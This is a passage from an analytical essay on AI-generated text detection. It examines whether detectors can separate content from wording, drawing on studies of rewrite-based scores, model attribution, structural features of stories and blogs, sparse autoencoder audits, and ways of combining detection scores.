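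Many cases will be less clear, because an outline can contain anything from a single sentence to every point in the essay. As the person supplies more of the content, D(content) should shrink towards zero, and so should the gap that a detector can guarantee. The models in Madler's study worked only from a brief. Researchers could measure how much that matters by giving a model increasingly detailed briefs for the same post and recording when the structural classifier stops labelling the result as AI-generated. If a page of notes were enough to prevent detection, the current figures would apply to AI writing from short prompts, but much less to the way many people work with a model.

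## Whether content can be separated from wording at all

The comparisons so far assume that a detector can measure content separately from wording, at least roughly. A sceptic would say that a "content score" may instead reflect wording that survived the rewrite, habits of the model that did the rewriting, or choices about presentation, which are neither ideas nor phrases. If so, the comparisons are partly between two measures of the same thing.

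*CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated peer reviews, defines content as the core of meaning, claims and ideas that should stay the same across different phrasings or translations. In a peer review, that includes the reviewer's criticisms and recommendations. This definition gives researchers a useful test, which is to reword a text and check whether its score changes. But an unchanged score doesn't prove that the score reflects ideas, because the rewording may have left many of the original words in place.

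### What a plain rewrite leaves behind

One prompt that Bao and colleagues tried for preserving expression replaces a text's key ideas with placeholders. For the puppy story, it produced a template in which a person walks through a location, spots a subject, picks it up, reads the identifier and takes it to the destination. Nearly all the original nouns are gone, but the verbs still convey the plot.

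A rewrite that keeps a story's content can also keep much of its wording. In the simplified puppy story, which is one sentence long, Jane finds a puppy in the park, reads its collar tag and returns it to its "grateful owner". Eight of the sentence's ten content words come from the original, counting "reading" as a form of "read". Some of that overlap is unavoidable, since any retelling has to mention a puppy. But the rewrite also kept "grateful", when the writer could have used "thankful", "relieved" or "delighted".

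Bao and colleagues measured how similar their rewrites were to the originals in meaning and in grammar. They had used the same measures on humanized texts, where similarity of meaning varied by 6.1% and grammatical similarity by 23.1%. The simplified rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning but differed in grammar. The generic-topic rewrites did the reverse, though less consistently.

These checks overlook vocabulary. The grammar measure compares sequences of parts of speech, so it treats "grateful" and "beholden", both adjectives, as identical. A rewrite could rearrange every sentence, score low on grammatical similarity and still reuse most of the original's words, which strongly affect the probabilities a detector measures. Counting how many replaceable words survive would test more directly whether content has been separated from wording.

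Bao and colleagues also tested whether their scores depend on the rewriting model. When they calibrated their detector on rewrites by GPT-4o and tested it on rewrites by Qwen3-4B, the AUROC was 0.900, compared with 0.901 when Qwen3-4B produced both sets of rewrites. They conclude that the scores reflect the texts and not artefacts of the rewriting model. The result is good evidence against an artefact peculiar to one model, but two models told to simplify a story may both keep the word "grateful", and swapping them would not reveal that.

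The correlation between the content score and the original score, which was 0.69 on RAID under most alterations, is harder to interpret. Some correlation would remain even if the rewrite removed all style, because both scores tend to be higher for AI texts than for human ones. With scores about as accurate as these, that alone would produce a correlation of roughly 0.25. The original score should also vary with the content score because the original text includes the content.

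Synonym changes are a sharper test because they should change the original score but not a pure content score, which would weaken the correlation between the two. Instead, the correlation rose to 0.80. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the other alterations include invisible spaces and lookalike letters. A rewriting model probably removes these, which would lower the correlation for that group. Even so, 0.80 is high for a change that should affect only one of the scores. Together with the failure on synonyms described earlier, it suggests that the rewrite reduces the influence of the original wording but does not eliminate it.

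Very short rewrites raise another doubt about whether content can be separated from wording. When Bao and colleagues capped each rewrite at 25 tokens, enough to cover little more than the opening of an essay, their detector kept most of its advantage on Humanize-16K, with an AUROC of 0.870.

The cap reduces detection much more on RAID, at least when false accusations must be rare. The table shows the share of AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate.

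| Detector | Humanize-16K | RAID |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT alone | 55% | 39% |
| With rewrites of up to 25 tokens | 62% | 42% |
| With rewrites of up to 200 tokens | 63% | 61% |

On RAID, nearly all the improvement depends on the longer rewrites, as one would expect if the ideas in the rest of the text mattered. On Humanize-16K, a rewrite of the first sentence alone gives almost all the improvement. This may reflect a real difference in content, such as AI essays opening with a generality where students open with an anecdote, or the rewrite may preserve a telling phrase from the original. Researchers could test this by scoring the original first sentence without rewriting it. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from looking at openings separately, not from removing their style.

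### Telling five models apart after rewriting

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a text reveal the model that wrote it by destroying different parts. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 and collected 11,000 answers from each. A classifier trained to identify the model behind each answer was right 97.1% of the time on answers it had not seen, compared with 20% for guessing.

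Next they altered all the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Version of the answers | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Special characters removed | 95.1% |
| Special characters removed, words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Special characters removed, letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Paraphrased by a model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese by a model | 91.8% |
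| Summarised in one paragraph by a model | 58.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |

(The paper's table of rewritten answers gives 97.8% for the originals, but the rest of the paper has 97.1%.)

The paraphrase and translation results don't fully support Sun and colleagues' inference that meaning identifies a model better than exact word choice does. A translated answer has entirely new words, but it can keep the headings, bullet points, length and order of the original, and a classifier identified the model from formatting alone 73.1% of the time. Sun and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the rewritten text each time, so it could learn from any of these features that remained.

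The summaries are better evidence that the models' answers differ in content. Putting every answer into one paragraph removes the lists and headings, and using the same model to summarise them all makes the wording more uniform. Accuracy fell to 58.1%, still almost three times chance. Some original phrases probably survived, but the models also seem to have chosen different things to say.

The shuffled answers also mix style with content. If an answer about school uniforms mentions £45, the number is still there after shuffling. Shuffling removes grammar and organisation but keeps the vocabulary, while translation replaces the vocabulary but can keep the organisation. About nine in ten answers remain identifiable after either change. Much of the evidence about the source must therefore appear in more than one aspect of the text, so the evidence that remains after a rewrite may include style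 as well as content.

This experiment only distinguishes models from one another. When Sun and colleagues asked a model to describe the differences, it called ChatGPT's answers detailed and Claude's concise. That kind of difference could survive translation, but it wouldn't show whether a person had written the text. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more for four models without chat training, from 87.3% to 71.7%, where chance is 25%.

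### Whether structure is content

A classifier that uses only answers to questions about a text has no access to its wording, but the questions may still concern presentation. In the blog posts that Madler studied, the strongest sign of AI authorship is an ending that restates the thesis, and deleting that ending would remove no claims. Bao and colleagues count the organisation of discourse as part of expression, and their plain restatement of a text would probably drop the repetition. The strongest sign under one measure of content may therefore disappear under another.

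Bodily imagery raises a similar problem in fiction. Russell and colleagues contrast a human author who writes that a character "felt afraid" with an AI story that conveys the same emotion through a tightening chest and cold sweat. They count this as a narrative feature and group it with their questions about characters, which were the most accurate structural group when used alone. One could call the cold sweat content, since it happens in the story and a film would show it. But an editor can replace it with "felt afraid" in a few seconds, whereas adding a subplot takes a major rewrite.

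Narrative theory distinguishes a story (its events and characters) from the way someone presents it, which includes flashbacks, withheld information and point of view. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, a November 2026 audit of the *StoryScope* measures, cites this distinction. Of the 265 questions outside the style section in *StoryScope*, 66 are about time, revelation or perspective.

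The accuracy of structural features seems to come from both the ideas in a text and their presentation. In the experiments by Russell and colleagues, questions about plot alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.745 and questions about events 0.678. Among the questions about presentation, those on perspective gave 0.713, revelation 0.672 and time 0.620.

Other readers seem able to apply the researchers' boundary between structure and style. When a model classified 40 of Madler's questions, one annotator agreed with it on 90% of them and another on 97.5%. This agreement shows that the rule is clear, but it doesn't show that the boundary is in the right place.

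### Models as readers

Style could also affect the answers, because Gemini read the original prose when it answered the questions in both studies. If polished, machine-like sentences made Gemini more likely to answer that a story explains its theme, the classifier would be detecting style through a feature labeled as structural.

Gemini gave consistent answers across five repeated readings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for stories and 0.89 for blogs, where 1 is perfect agreement. It also agreed closely with Madler's two annotators, with an average kappa of 0.95 on 19 questions about 12 posts. But a model can be consistently biased, and 12 posts is a small sample.

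The *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* audit found much less agreement. Its author answered 14 of the *StoryScope* questions again for 400 AI stories, revising labels drafted with AI help and without seeing the original answers or which model wrote each story. For 200 of the stories, the audit compares the two sets of answers:

| Question | Identical answers |
|---|---|
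| Main grammatical person of the narration | 85.5% |
| Whether there is a single clear climax | 79.5% |
| How often the story jumps in time | 62.0% |
| How explicit the causal links are | 29.0% |
| Whether the protagonist initiates or reacts | 28.5% |
| Which types of relationship appear | 2.5% |

The last figure is based on a strict measure, since a single missing relationship counts as disagreement, even though the two lists overlapped by about 40% on average. On questions with scales, a reader choosing 3 where Gemini chose 4 also lowers agreement. Still, agreement was much higher on concrete facts than on most questions of judgement.

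The audit also tested whether these disagreements affect a broader finding, the likeness of stories by different models. It used an index:

index = (D_similar − D_same) / D_similar

D_same is the average distance between the answers for two models' stories when both stories come from the same prompt, and D_similar is the average distance when the prompts are only similar. An index of 0.4 means the answers are 40% closer when the stories share a prompt than when their prompts are similar. Across 40 prompts, the index averaged 0.380 with Gemini's answers and 0.187 with the new answers.

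The index halved partly because both distances grew. D_same rose from 0.138 to 0.320 and D_similar from 0.253 to 0.404, while the gap between them shrank only from 0.115 to 0.084. Random errors in the new coding could produce that pattern, but so could Gemini overlooking real differences. Because the audit used one human annotator, it can't determine which answers are better.

The audit includes no human stories, so it does not test detection. A classifier can work with odd answers if they still differ reliably between human and AI texts. The audit's findings are a more serious problem for descriptions of AI fiction, because a question on which readers rarely agree may not measure what it appears to measure.

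### What the briefs leave out

The AI texts in both structural studies came from short inferred premises or briefs, so some of the differences may reflect missing information, as Madler warns. For example, human posts referred to historical dates or periods more often, by 28 percentage points, but a model given only a brief might not have the relevant dates. Missing information is a much weaker explanation for the restated thesis, because leaving out a closing summary doesn't require extra facts.

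The prompts also supply some of the content. In the *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* audit, the likeness index averaged 0.40 when each prompt was compared with its nearest neighbour, but 0.25 among the 690 prompts with a very similar neighbour. Those prompts may differ from the rest in other ways, but the drop suggests that much of the likeness comes from the premise. Each premise came from a human story, so the AI stories in this collection contain some human content.

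### Different mistakes

Madler's best argument that structure isn't just a proxy for style is that the structure classifier made 29 errors and the style classifier made 101, but they shared only nine. That is still more overlap than chance would produce if the errors were spread evenly over all the posts.

However, both classifiers made most of their mistakes on human posts, which creates some overlap by itself. The structural classifier misjudged 20 of the 290 human posts. The style classifier's macro-F1 of 0.881, together with its 101 errors, implies that it misjudged about 93 of them. If the mistakes on human posts were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

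20 × 93 / 290 ≈ 6.4

Nine is only slightly higher, and chance could easily explain the difference. So human posts that resembled AI writing in style were not much more likely than other human posts to resemble it in structure. The estimate is rough because there were so few structural errors, but it supports Madler's conclusion that the two sets of questions measure largely different things.

### Meaning vectors and topic

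Comparing meaning vectors is the weakest way to test whether content is evidence of authorship, because the vectors largely reflect subject matter. An essay in favour of school uniforms and one against them share a topic and many words, so their vectors may be close. If two essays use the same argument but one is about uniforms and the other about volcanoes, their vectors will probably be further apart.

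This weakens conclusions on both sides of the dispute. SemDetect's poor results may show only that topic is a weak clue to authorship. Bao and colleagues found that rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning, but this may show mainly that the rewrites kept the same topic.

The *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* audit looked for similar prompts by comparing their meaning vectors, then repeated the analysis by comparing their words. The average likeness index was 0.406 with the vectors and 0.410 with the words. The two methods may have picked different prompts, but using vectors instead of words barely changed the average.

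Vectors from inside a language model can also mix topic with authorship. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examined them with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another model described in words what each feature responded to. In a detector built on an ordinary language model, the most influential features mostly responded to topic and type of source, such as HTML code and software licences. Dugan and colleagues suggest that detectors of this kind may depend more on such shortcuts than on style.

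In the autoencoders adapted to the detection data, the top feature responded to stock phrases that chatbots use when declining personal questions. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's list of visible habits also includes refusals and leftover labels from chat templates. Such traces are excellent evidence that a machine wrote the text, but they have little to do with an essay's ideas or prose style.

The mixture of content and style is especially clear in detectors of AI-generated peer reviews. In the tests by Dugan and colleagues, the feature that pointed most strongly to GPT-4o responded to questions asking the paper's authors for more detail or clarification, which is arguably content. Other influential features responded to the word "potential", the word "thorough" and a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in more than 54,000 AI reviews and 11 human ones. Signs of human authorship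 included "I" at the start of a sentence and the hedge "seems". *CoCoNUTS* argues that detectors of AI reviews should focus on where the ideas came from, but a detector trained without that restriction evidently uses any feature that helps it distinguish AI reviews from human ones.

Dugan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate valid evidence from spurious evidence. They argue that if a model always formats its reviews in the same odd way, there is a good case for letting a detector use that formatting.

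### What overlapping signals add to each other

Two scores don't have to be independent to be worth combining. Suppose the human and AI averages are d₁ standard deviations apart on one score and d₂ apart on the other, and the scores have a correlation of ρ within each class. If both classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the best combination separates them by D, where

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

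In the 2025 experiments on RAID, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.807 on the original text and 0.774 on content alone, which correspond to separations of about 1.23 and 1.06. The overall correlation of 0.69 corresponds to about 0.59 within each class. The formula then gives D ≈ 1.30, or an AUROC of about 0.82, hardly better than Binoculars alone. (This is a rough estimate, since the accuracies and the correlation come from different papers.)

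The combination actually reached 0.886. The two clouds therefore probably have different shapes, and disguised text is a likely reason. Disguising a text can push its original score down towards the human range while lowering the restatement's score less. A classifier that has learned how the two scores usually go together can detect the mismatch, even when neither score is unusual by itself.

This is the best practical answer to the sceptic. The combination can work even if the restatement keeps some of the original wording, as long as a disguise affects the two scores differently. Synonym changes are difficult to detect because they seem to affect both scores in much the same way, which leaves little mismatch.

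Structural and style questions also work better together. Combining them added only one to three points of macro-F1 for telling human texts from AI ones, but it added more when Russell and colleagues asked a classifier to identify which of six sources had written a story. On that task, style alone scored 0.604, structure alone 0.684 and both together 0.773.

Adding a score can still make detection worse at a particular threshold. Adding a content score to Binoculars, for example, lowered the share of AI texts it caught at a 5% false positive rate. A combined score also doesn't show why a text was flagged. That may not matter to a teacher who forbids all AI help, but an editor who allows polishing needs to know whether the ideas or only the wording came from a model. Showing the two scores separately would help only a little, because each reflects some of what the other is supposed to measure.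 When Li and colleagues gave each score its own threshold to sort texts into the four kinds of authorship, they did no better than guessing.
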